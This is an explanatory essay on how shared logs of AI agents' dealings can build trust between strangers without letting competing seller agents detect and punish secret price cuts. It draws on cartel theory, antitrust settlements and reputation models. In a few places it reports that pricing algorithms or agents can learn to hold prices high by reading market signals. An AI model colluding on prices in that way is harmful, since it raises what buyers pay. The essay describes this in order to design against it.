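# Design rules for shared agent logs that allow cooperation without enabling cartels

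## Shared records, cooperation and what a cartel must be able to see

A shared log is a store of records about AI agents' past dealings that more than one agent or owner can consult. An AI agent here means a program that acts in a market for a person or firm by finding suppliers, negotiating, placing orders and paying. Each record describes one transaction or one reporting period, and each item in a record, such as the price or whether the goods came on time, is a field. Agents consult the log to decide whether to deal with a stranger, but competing sellers can also use it to check that none of them is charging less than the others expect. Economists call it collusion when competitors keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement, and they call a group that does so a cartel. Design rules for shared logs aim to help agents choose partners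 without helping cartels police their members.

### Why strangers need a record

An agent with a task can do it itself, pass it to a sub-agent it knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never dealt with. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out these options and notes that cost and confidence may differ between them. A log matters most in the last case. An unfamiliar agent can advertise its skills by publishing an "Agent Card" under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard that helps agents from different organisations find each other. But the card is only the agent's own claim, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, and somebody has to vouch for it. Feedback from earlier customers is better evidence, and registries that collect it have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve*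 (2026).

Game theory explains why records can keep strangers honest. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a single trade as a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater gains more than 1 and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, both get nothing. Each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two traders with no past or future dealings both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

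In a repeated game, players face the same choice repeatedly and can base each move on what they have learned about earlier ones. A deviation is a departure from what the group expects, which among honest traders means cheating. Whether deviating is profitable depends partly on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future profit, including for the chance that the agent or the market will no longer exist. At 10 per cent a year, 100 due next week is worth 99.8 today. An agent whose owner may delete it next month has a far higher discount rate, so it has much less to lose from a bad reputation.

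Cooperation also depends on monitoring, which is whatever lets participants find out, exactly or with error, what the others did. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) distinguishes perfect monitoring, where every player sees every action, from public monitoring, where all players see the same, possibly noisy signal, and from private monitoring, where each player may see something different.

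Two traders who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, but most agents in an open market won't meet repeatedly. Milgrom and colleagues prove that honesty can survive constant changes of partner, provided that traders care enough about the future and that news of their conduct spreads. A trader who cheats one partner is then punished by the next. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the general theory of self-enforcing agreements to cases where partners change. Online marketplaces rely on this principle. An eBay buyer and seller may, as Wolitzky observes, live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, but a bad rating drives away other buyers.

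Spreading the news takes a lot of effort, though. Milgrom and colleagues use the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries as their historical example. In their account, private judges spared merchants the work of following everybody's affairs, and passed on "just enough information to the right people in the right circumstances". Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that casts doubt on whether the merchants' law ever existed as a legal code. The theorem doesn't depend on that history, and the quoted phrase would serve quite well as a specification for an agent log.

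### Five carriers and a secret price cut

Suppose five carrier agents sell deliveries in one market. Each makes 1,000 deliveries a week at a cost of 100 apiece. Competition would push the price down towards 100, but the five hold it at 120, so each earns a profit of 20,000 a week. One of them then quietly offers shippers a price of 118. Its deliveries double to 2,000 and its profit rises to 36,000, while the other four drop to 750 deliveries each. The group's total profit falls from 100,000 to 96,000, but the agent that cut its price gains 16,000.

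Demand also goes up and down by itself. If it happens to fall by a quarter in a week when nobody cuts, the figures look like this:

| | Ordinary week | Secret cut | Weak week, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in the whole market | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| The fifth carrier's deliveries | 1,000 | 2,000 | 750 |
| Each other carrier's deliveries | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| Each other carrier's profit | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

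Each of the four loyal carriers gets 750 jobs in a week when the fifth carrier cuts its price, and also in a week when demand is weak. Comparing notes would not tell them which had happened. They could find out from the fifth carrier's volume, the price on a single one of its invoices, or the market total.

### What collusion needs

A cartel needs a common understanding of what each member will charge, a way to detect deviations, and a punishment. Here the members only have to agree on a price of 120, but in most real markets the understanding has to cover rush jobs, large customers and much else. Suppose the punishment is that all five drop the price to 100 for a while, which costs each of them 20,000 a week. If the others are certain to notice a secret price cut, one week of punishment is enough, because it outweighs the 16,000 a member gains from a week of cutting. If they notice only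 half the time, a one-week punishment costs the cutter 10,000 on average, so the group needs two weeks. If they notice one time in ten, it needs nine weeks.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion mainly as a problem of detecting secret price cuts. He assumed that the few sellers in a market would like to collude, and argued that secret price cuts stop them. Once rivals discover a cut, they match it and the gain disappears. Where they discover cuts slowly or incompletely, a cartel has to settle for a price not much above the competitive one, so that its members have little to gain from cutting it.

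Rivals may hear about a discount from the customers who get it. If each customer has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. A carrier that wins its extra thousand jobs from one large retailer can therefore probably hide the discount, but not if it wins them from a thousand small shops. Stigler concluded that collusion often holds against small buyers even when it fails against big ones.

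If rivals can't see a secret price cut directly, they have to infer it from the customers they lose, but customers also switch sellers for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to judging whether a die is loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but has more reason for suspicion if the same rate persists over 1,000 rounds. Stigler calculated how much business a price cutter could take before rivals concluded that it was cutting prices. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer stays with its usual seller, the cutter could raise its sales by about 5 per cent at the expense of each rival, or about 50 per cent in all. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit on its total gain fell to about 29 per cent.

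That pool is a shared log, and it removes about two-fifths of the room for secret competition without containing any prices. Its weakness, as Stigler noticed, is that a member supplying the data may be the one secretly cutting prices. A log that takes its entries from the payment system rather than the sellers would not have this weakness.

His predictions about buyers matter even more for agents. Governments often open sealed bids in public, with every bidder's name and price, and he called this "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". He expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices fully and correctly, and badly where the important buyers keep changing, because sellers then can't tell whether a rival has lured a customer away. Agents that buy once and move on most need a log before they can trust a seller. Their turnover also protects them from cartels,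 but a log that publishes the prices they paid removes that protection.

Stigler's evidence for all this was thin, and he himself called it only "fairly favorable". Among American steel products in 1939, those whose actual prices varied most also sold at the largest average discounts from list price. The average discount was 8.8 per cent for cold-rolled strip, with a standard deviation of 9.8, and 0.9 per cent for cold-finished bars, with a standard deviation of 3.4. He read the variation as a sign of poor market knowledge. But if most buyers pay the list price or less, a large average discount and a wide spread will tend to appear together regardless of how much anyone knows about the market.

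### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose firms choose how much to produce but can't see one another's output. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on random demand. The firms agree to restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, every firm returns to the output it would choose in ordinary competition among a few sellers for a fixed number of periods, and then the restriction resumes. In equilibrium, the extra profit a firm would make by producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the higher risk of setting off this price war.

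Firms therefore never cheat, but price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, but they fight anyway because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. In this model, price wars sustain the cartel, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that sends its members weekly price data. In any normal week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war, so there is about one war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's separate estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

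If these numbers applied to the five carriers and a war cut profits to zero, the carriers would collude for 40 of every 50 weeks and fight for ten, so each would average 16,000 a week. A war would cost each carrier ten weeks at that average, or 160,000. A secret price cut worth 16,000 would then be not worth the risk only if it raised the chance of a war by at least ten percentage points, from 2.5 per cent to 12.5.

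If the carriers have a log that shows exactly who delivered how much at what price, they detect every price cut and never mistake a weak week for one. The price wars stop, each carrier earns 20,000 every week, and the shippers lose their ten cheap weeks, which were worth a million to them (5,000 deliveries a week at 20 less, for ten weeks). Green and Porter say that their model does not fit an industry where firms have completely accurate and current figures on market shares, or where transactions are few and publicly announced. A full log would put the carriers in such an industry.

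Unlike the firms in that model, which see a common price but not each other's sales, the carriers negotiate prices in private, and their volumes might become known. Harrington and Skrzypacz studied this arrangement in *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (2007) because real cartels had used it. Members of the lysine cartel checked their yearly tonnage against targets. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports.

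If total demand is fixed, the threat of a general price war triggered by lopsided market shares cannot sustain collusion. Suppose two sellers agree to start a price war whenever either one's share passes 70 per cent. If one seller cuts its price slightly, its own share becomes more likely to pass 70 per cent and its rival's becomes equally less likely to, so the overall chance of a price war doesn't change. Collusion becomes possible again if sellers who sold too much compensate those who sold too little, as the citric acid producers did through sales to one another. A cartel has to know who sold what to arrange this, so the names in a log can be as useful to it as the numbers.

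### The same history, read by buyers and by rivals

A full record of one of the cutter's orders might hold these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Carrier | the fifth carrier |
| Shipper | a furniture shop |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:05 |
| On-time delivery | yes |
| Price | 118 per delivery |
| Quantity | 40 deliveries |
| Spare capacity | 300 more deliveries this week |
| Comment | "Careful with fragile goods" |

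The useful entry is the "yes" for the next shipper and the 118 for the four rivals. Anyone who can read the 118 the same day doesn't need to infer anything from lost customers.

Trust between buyer and seller and discipline among sellers depend on the same mechanism. In both cases, people or programs behave well because they expect others to respond to a record of what they did. The proof in Milgrom and colleagues works whether "honest" means delivering on time or charging 120, since a cartel regards a carrier that gives shippers a better price as the cheat. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that agent markets keep tamper-proof ledgers of transactions and decisions, with persistent identities and reputations. A ledger of transactions contains many market signals, and the paper also warns that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high merely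 by observing such signals.

Shared information can harm competition even without a cartel, because a firm that expects its rivals to spot and match a price cut may never make it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in a case about reports that circulated among meat processors, uses the term "market observability" for how far firms can see their competitors' strategic choices. According to the department, the risk grows when the information is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, and if only one side of the market has access, that side gains an advantage in bargaining. Antitrust agencies have also defined safety zones, conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of information.

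These features suggest that buyers and cartels may use a log in different ways. They may need different facts. A shipper wants to know whether the carrier turns up, and can learn the price by asking for a quote, while a cartel wants prices or volumes. They are also different readers, as long as a carrier can't pose as a shipper. Their timing may differ, since last quarter's punctuality still helps a shipper judge a carrier, but a cartel would rather learn of a price cut while it is happening. They may also need different levels of precision. A shipper can choose well from a rough score, but the carriers in a cartel have to tell a price of 118 from one of 120, or the loss of a customer to another member from a slow week.

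None of these distinctions is clear-cut. A log that withholds every price and reports only that a carrier delivered 970 of 1,000 orders on time still reveals the carrier's volume. In the week of the secret price cut, the total would be 2,000 orders instead of 1,000, which could alert rivals to the cut.

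## The antitrust rules on exchanging information

Trade associations, pay surveys and benchmarking firms posed the same problem long before AI agents did. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to exchange information can violate it even if nobody agrees on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another, on request, the latest price they charged or quoted to a particular customer. But in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court accepted that exchanging price data can also make a market more competitive. Judges therefore assess each exchange in the context of its own market. Engineers have to choose the fields and delays of a shared log before a court can rule on it, and for many years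 the American antitrust agencies offered some numerical guidance.

### The 1996 safety zone

The numbers come from a document about doctors and hospitals, who often take part in surveys of what others charge and pay. In the *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, declared that they would not challenge such a survey, absent extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

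- A third party, such as a government agency, a consultant or a trade association, manages the survey.
- The data are more than three months old.
- At least five providers contribute to each published statistic.
- No provider's data make up more than 25 per cent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- The figures are aggregated enough that no reader can identify what a particular provider charges or pays.

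A survey that missed one of these conditions wasn't automatically illegal. The agencies would weigh its benefits against its risks, though they were much stricter about exchanges of future prices. They were more lenient about quality data, and a separate statement let providers jointly give purchasers medical data, such as treatment outcomes, without meeting these numerical conditions. A record of whether a carrier delivered on time is closer to that kind of data than to a price survey.

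Businesses outside health care also adopted the conditions, because the reasoning had little to do with medicine and few other official documents gave numbers. In 2016, the agencies recommended a looser version in guidance for personnel managers on pay surveys. Under that version, a neutral party should manage the survey, the data should be relatively old, and there should be enough sources that none can be identified.

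In an ordinary week, each of the five carriers makes 20 per cent of the deliveries, so they would qualify and a third party could publish their average price after three months. In the week of the secret price cut, the fifth carrier makes 2,000 of the 5,000 deliveries, or 40 per cent, and the average fails the 25 per cent test. In a weak week without a cut, the shares stay at 20 per cent and the average passes. If a log applied the test week by week, the loyal carriers could therefore tell from a missing average, three months late, that there had been a price cut and not just a weak week. Averaging over a whole year would mostly fix this, because one unusual week hardly changes anyone's yearly share.

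### Withdrawal without a replacement

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. In a speech explaining the department's decision, Doha Mekki, then a senior official in its antitrust division, argued that a third party that manages an exchange can do as much harm as competitors who talk directly, and sometimes more. Machine learning and pricing algorithms can also make old data useful again, so three months may no longer be long enough. The department was also concerned about concentrated markets, where a few large firms can learn a lot from combined figures. The old conditions excluded the most concentrated markets, since four equal firms can't supply five contributors, but they allowed exchanges among five equal firms, which is few enough for the cartel in the carrier example.

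In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which applied to every industry. The guidelines set no minimum count or age for shared data. Under them, an exchange was riskier if it covered prices, output or costs, if it concerned current or future conduct rather than past conduct, and if it concerned individual firms rather than groups. Two of the five trade commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the withdrawal, partly because the agencies had no replacement.

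In February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations. When the U.S. Department of Justice explained in May what makes an information exchange dangerous, it cited its 2023 merger guidelines on how well firms can observe one another. That suggests it still had no new guidance on exchanges.

### The European guidelines

The European Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) explain how the Commission applies Article 101 of the EU treaty to dealings between competitors. Article 101 bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The guidelines contain no numerical safety zone, and the assessment depends on whether the information is commercially sensitive, meaning that it could reduce competitors' uncertainty about what the others are doing or will do. An exchange of pricing intentions can count as a restriction "by object", in which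 case the Commission doesn't have to prove that it affected the market.

Old or aggregated data are less likely to raise antitrust concerns. The Commission sets no fixed age at which data become historic, because that depends on the market, including how often firms buy, sell and renegotiate. The rules also apply when firms pass information through a platform or a shared algorithm. For data pools, the Commission advises that each participant generally see only its own data and combined figures for the others, and suggests having an independent manager, bound by confidentiality, run the pool.

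A reputation log can't follow that advice in every field. Minimum counts can protect prices and volumes, but the log has to show each carrier's punctuality separately, because combined figures for five carriers don't help a shipper decide which one to trust.

### What Agri Stats may still publish

Two recent American settlements contain much more detailed rules. One concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collects data from competing meat processors and sells reports back to them. Participating processors accounted for more than 90 per cent of American sales of broiler chicken, 80 per cent of pork and 90 per cent of turkey, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026).

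According to the complaint, which the Department of Justice (2026) published together with the proposed judgment, Agri Stats downloaded figures straight from the processors' ledgers, audited them and converted them to common measures. Stigler had worried that members of a pool might lie about their own price cuts, which an audited download largely prevents. Processors also watched who was taking part. When Seaboard temporarily left the pork reports in 2017, a vice president at its rival Smithfield wrote to ask when it would be back.

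For each product, a processor learned its rank, how its price compared with the national average and the average of the top quarter, and how much more it would earn by charging either average. Some categories contained only two processors. The data was 6 to 13 days old in weekly reports and 30 to 60 days old in monthly reports, too recent to meet the 1996 conditions. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers and restaurants.

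Production figures could be just as useful as prices. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, assured investors that it made no sense to raise output, because he judged from Agri Stats information that nobody else was going to.

Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. With a few exceptions, it may report costs, production and labour only as industry totals, industry averages or averages by quartile. It may show a processor its own figures and the quartile they fall in, but not its exact rank. It may not reveal who contributed data or how many contributors a figure is based on.

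Paragraph VI.D sets minimum counts for reports that cover at least 50 per cent of American sales in their segment. Each total or average must include at least three processors, and no processor may supply more than 70 per cent of the report's data. Each quartile average must include at least three "complexes", which are single facilities such as a hatchery or a processing plant, but the three need not belong to different companies. These requirements don't apply to reports with lower coverage, although the general ban on showing one contributor's figures still does.

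Paragraph VI.E requires data to be at least 45 days old on average. If the data reflect a production decision, such as how many breeder chicks to place, the decision must be at least 90 days old. February's figures, for example, can't appear before April 1, when they are between 32 and 59 days old. The 45-day rule ends reports on the previous week but barely changes the schedule of ordinary monthly reports. The 90-day rule affects those reports more, because it delays figures that would show a rival's plans while the chickens are still growing.

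The exceptions are set separately for each data field. Agri Stats may still show anonymised figures from individual contributors in certain animal feed reports, but in the breeder reports, for example, it must leave out bird weights, ages and mortality, which a competitor could use to estimate future meat supply. Contributors also decide whether their individual figures appear.

Anyone in the United States can now buy most of the reports, which gives buyers some of the information that processors have. Agri Stats may not require outsiders to contribute data or charge them more than the average price that single-plant processors pay. A monitor selected by the government and paid by Agri Stats checks compliance for up to seven years.

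Express Markets, a subsidiary of Agri Stats, may still publish average chicken prices, because it has always sold them to buyers as well as processors and doesn't show figures for individual companies. It may add a product category only if at least five processors make the product, none of them has more than 50 per cent of the product's American sales, and three meat buyers have asked for the category.

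*DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reported on September 11 that a Minnesota federal court had given the settlement final approval.

The list of permitted statistics matters as much as the minimum counts, as the example of the carriers shows. A total for all five carriers satisfies the three-contributor rule and names none of them, but it is enough for the loyal carriers to tell whether another carrier cut its price or demand was weak that week. The minimum count does nothing to prevent this, though the age rule would delay it by about six weeks.

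### How much the reports raised prices

The U.S. Department of Justice summarises two estimates of the reports' effect by the government's economic expert, Marc Rysman. One compared how often chicken processors raised prices that the sales reports marked as low with how often they cut prices marked as high. If prices were merely drifting back towards the average, the two should happen about equally often. Rysman took the ten products at the top and the ten at the bottom of the reports' ranking by "economic impact" and followed their prices for one and two months. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low as to cut one that looked high.

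This fits the documents, in which processors used the reports to find price increases. Some of this imbalance would appear whenever chicken prices were rising generally, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how well the regression controlled for that.

His other method measured how prices changed when reporting started or stopped. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After allowing for other influences on prices, Rysman found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent when processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 per cent after a reporting programme began and fell by about 8.6 per cent after it ended.

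No court tested these estimates at trial. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, in April 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case before trial, which it had set for May 18, but the parties settled first. Agri Stats admitted nothing. The figures 14.7 and 13.6 are also the top of a range of estimates, as "up to" indicates.

There are other reasons for caution. Processors who have just been sued over their prices may compete harder whether or not they still receive reports. The suspension also came shortly before the pandemic, which shut meat plants and disrupted demand from restaurants, so the result depends heavily on the adjustments for other influences. The bacon figures also don't cancel out, since a price that starts at 100, rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 8.6 per cent ends at about 110. Processors might have kept some of the increase after the reports stopped,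 or something else might have pushed bacon prices up.

Still, bacon is useful evidence because its price moved in the expected direction both times. Together, the estimates make it likely that the reports raised prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It's impossible to tell from them which feature was responsible, because the reports combined rankings, plant-level figures, recent data and personal advice on raising prices. A log designer therefore learns little from them about whether 45 days is long enough or whether three contributors are enough.

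### RealPage and data that train a model

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and by its own estimate it controls at least 80 per cent of the American market for such software. Landlords supplied it with rents, discounts, lease terms and future vacancies, updated every night, and the software used this private information to recommend prices to their competitors. Landlords could therefore benefit from their rivals' records without reading them. AI agents could use a shared log in the same way, through a pricing model that doesn't reveal the entries.

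The proposed judgment, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), distinguishes two stages, one of which is "runtime operation", when the software recommends a rent for a particular building. At that stage RealPage generally may not use competitors' private data. It also may not show landlords such data, however old, aggregated or anonymous, apart from a narrow exception for old market surveys.

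"Model training" is the earlier stage, in which RealPage uses data to build models that predict, for instance, whether a tenant will renew a lease. To train these models, it may use competitors' data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Rents are more restricted, and RealPage may use them to train only the model that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer.

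The U.S. Department of Justice chose these ages because most leases last 12 months and only about 7 per cent last longer. Once a database copy is at least 16 months old, RealPage may treat the leases in it as no longer active, which should exclude nearly all current ones. In the Agri Stats case, the department made the more general point that data several months old can still describe today's market if contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year. By this reasoning, a month-old price is quite stale if carriers give a new quote for every order, but still current if shippers sign yearly contracts.

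Models may not identify geographic effects for areas smaller than the whole country, except that the three existing models may identify them by state. The department justifies this exception by arguing that states tend to be larger than the local markets in the case. But the Providence metropolitan area includes all of Rhode Island and part of Massachusetts, so a variable for Rhode Island would cover less than the local market.

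An exception covers landlords with too little history of their own. RealPage may lend such a landlord data from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it can't lend the same data to competing owners in one area. Otherwise, two rivals using the same borrowed data might end up with similar rents without exchanging any information.

Other terms require that landlords be free to reject the software's recommendations and that any limits on daily price changes apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, a period the government can extend by up to 18 months.

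*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

The conditions of 1996 and the two proposed judgments compare as follows:

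| | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats reports | RealPage model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Health-care prices and pay | Mainly costs, production and labour | Lease data, with rents in one model only |
| Minimum contributors | 5 | 3 | None |
| Largest contributor | 25% of a statistic | 70% of a report's data | No limit |
| Age | Over 3 months | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | 12 months, no active leases |
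| Who can see the results | Survey readers | Anyone who pays, for most reports | No landlord sees rivals' data |

### Too lax, or too hard on benchmarking?

The Agri Stats limits are looser than those of the old zone, which the same department withdrew as inadequate. They require three contributors instead of five, let one contributor supply 70 per cent of the data instead of 25, and require data to be 45 days old instead of three months. Even new price categories at Express Markets can include a processor with half of all sales. The department argues that the terms work together. Agri Stats can't sell its old price reports at any age, plant-level figures are mostly gone, and buyers can read what remains. That is a reasonable defence for meat, but the three-contributor rule depends on those other terms, so it isn't safe to copy into a log that also publishes prices.

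Some critics wanted the government to go to trial. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, condemned the department for dropping the Agri Stats case soon after the court let it proceed. The American Antitrust Institute attacked the RealPage settlement in a commentary submitted to the department with its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). The government told the court that the RealPage deal fully resolved the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). Several states are still pursuing RealPage and have asked the court to reject its argument that the federal deal makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

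The opposite complaint is that strict rules destroy useful benchmarking. Agri Stats has defended its reports as a way for processors to find and cut unnecessary costs. The U.S. Department of Justice concedes that a company that sees how efficient rivals work can become more efficient itself, but adds that quick imitation also reduces the reward for inventing a better method. A plant manager who used to see the figures of the best single plant will now see only the average for the best quarter of plants, which is a less demanding target.

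Uncertainty can also discourage useful sharing. Under the 1996 conditions, a small trade association could set up a pay survey without much legal advice. Now it has two settlements that bind other companies, and the U.S. Department of Justice says, in discussing the RealPage terms, that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts. Large platforms can pay lawyers to work out the limits for an agent log. Smaller operators may decide not to publish anything, including punctuality records that shippers need and that the old health-care policy would probably have treated leniently.

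## How much of a record cooperation needs

A cartel might use any field in a log, so a designer needs to know how little a log can contain while still letting strangers trust each other. Biologists and economists have studied this for decades as indirect reciprocity, where helping those who have helped others makes cooperation worthwhile even among strangers. Their models differ mainly in what a player can find out about a new partner.

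### One score for each agent

Many of these models use the donation game, which *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes as a particularly simple social interaction. A donor decides whether to give up an amount, c, to provide someone else with a larger benefit, b, and other people adjust the donor's reputation accordingly. The recipient can't repay the favour because the two won't meet again. For example, an agent could double-check the work it does for another agent, giving up 10 so that the other gains 40.

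In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring. Each player has a score that goes up when it helps and down when it refuses, and players help only those with good scores. This works only if enough players know the scores. Suppose the recipient of help gains b and the helper loses c. Let q be the chance that a player knows its partner's score, and suppose players help anyone whose score they don't know. If everyone has one chance to give and one to receive per round, a player that always helps gains b − c. One that never helps gains b from each partner who doesn't know its score, or (1 − q)b on average. The player that always helps does better if q is greater than c/b.

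In the example, a helper earns 30 a round. An agent that never helps earns 32 if one in five of its partners knows its score, but only 20 if half of them do. The two agents earn the same when one partner in four knows. So a log with a single number per agent could be enough to support cooperation, even if most partners never look at it, as long as the helper gives up much less than the recipient gains.

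An agent that refuses to help a cheat loses points, just as if it had refused an honest partner. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why this undermines the scheme. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 10 and improves its score by the same amount whoever receives the help. A selfish agent should therefore help everyone, including cheats, if the improvement is worth more than 10, and nobody if it is worth less. It is willing to treat good and bad partners differently only if the improvement is worth exactly 10, and even then it gains nothing by doing so. But a good score has value only if some agents do treat good and bad partners differently.

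### Excusing justified refusals

Standing rules fix this by excusing players who refuse to help a cheat. In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules that judge a donor by what it did, its own standing and the recipient's standing. They identified eight that sustain cooperation, now known as the "leading eight". All eight agree on five judgements and differ on the other three:

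| Situation | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient in good standing, donor good | Good | Bad |
| Recipient in good standing, donor bad | Good | Bad |
| Recipient in bad standing, donor good | Depends on the rule | Good |
| Recipient in bad standing, donor bad | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

One of the eight is stern-judging, which also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad player. The rule emerged from the evolutionary model in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), which attributes the rule's success partly to its lack of ambiguity.

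These rules need much more information than image scoring does. To judge whether agent A was right to refuse agent B, an observer has to know B's standing, which may depend on whether B was right to refuse agent C, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups could keep track of all this without a central record-keeper. The operator of a shared log could fill that role by working out each agent's standing and publishing it as a single word.

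Standing rules also work less well when observers disagree. Suppose B helps a good partner, but one observer mistakenly thinks that B refused. A shares this view and refuses to help B. The mistaken observer approves of A, but everyone else thinks A has refused a good partner. When some of them refuse to help A, the mistaken observer thinks badly of them, so one error leads observers to disagree about several agents.

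A press release from IST Austria describes a model by Christian Hilbe and colleagues in which information is incomplete and people make mistakes. In this model, strategies that had succeeded in earlier models did not lead to lasting cooperation, and in most cases did not evolve at all. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) note in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that the observers who assign reputations may also lack information about the players they judge, a possibility earlier studies had neglected.

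Agents that all read the same log share its errors, so those errors don't make their opinions diverge. This is a reason to prefer one public record over many private ones. But a cartel would also benefit from knowing which refusals to cooperate were justified. If one carrier cuts its price and another cuts in response, the rest could use a log that calculated standing from prices to decide which of the two to punish.

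### Counting bad marks

Clark and colleagues ask whether cooperation can survive on much simpler records, which depend only on an agent's own actions. They use the same kind of trade as Milgrom and colleagues, in which each side gains 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1 + g and the honest partner loses l. The immediate gain from cheating is therefore g if the partner is honest and l if the partner cheats.

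With simple records, honesty improves an agent's future prospects by the same amount, v, whoever its partner is. An agent will be honest with good partners only if v is more than g, and will cheat bad partners only if v is less than l. Both conditions can hold only if g is less than l, which economists call strategic complementarity. When both players give at once in the donation game, g and l are equal (both are a third in the example above), so image scoring fails because no value of v meets both conditions.

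Many real dealings satisfy the condition. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so if others join in. In a delivery market, careful work takes a carrier fairly little effort if the shipper has packed the goods properly and given the right address. If the shipper has done neither, the same care takes much more effort, so the carrier gains more by skipping it.

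Their strategy works as follows:

- The log counts an agent's bad marks. An agent gets one whenever it cheats, and occasionally by mistake when it was honest.
- An agent has a good record until its count reaches a limit, K. After that, its record is bad for good.
- Two agents with good records are honest with each other. If either has a bad record, both cheat.

The strategy requires an honest agent to cheat a bad partner, but the agent still gets a bad mark for it. The limit on bad marks therefore has to be high enough to allow for these marks as well as errors. But if it's too high, an agent with few marks can cheat honest partners for a long time without consequences.

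How much cooperation this allows depends partly on what an agent one mark away from the limit does when it meets a bad partner. Let m be the share of agents with good records, and suppose that agents stay in the market for a long time and the log makes few errors. The agent could be honest, lose l and keep its good record, and then expect m/(1 − m) profitable trades before it meets another bad partner. The strategy breaks down if this is worthwhile, so m/(1 − m) must be less than l, which means m must be less than l/(1 + l).

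A newcomer with no marks is instead tempted to cheat a good partner. It will lose m/(1 − m) trades because of the mark, but only if it stays long enough to reach the limit. The chance of that equals the share of agents with bad records, 1 − m. The expected loss is therefore m trades, which must be more than g.

So m has to lie between g and l/(1 + l), which is possible only if g is less than l/(1 + l). This is stricter than requiring g to be less than l. If g is 0.5, l has to be more than 1. Clark and colleagues prove that no other strategy with permanent bad records does better in this limit.

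In one calculated example, g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, and at most 71 per cent of agents can have good records. Agents meet at random, and a trade is honest only if both partners have good records, so only about 51 per cent of trades are honest. Simple records can therefore sustain cooperation, but almost half the opportunities for it are still lost.

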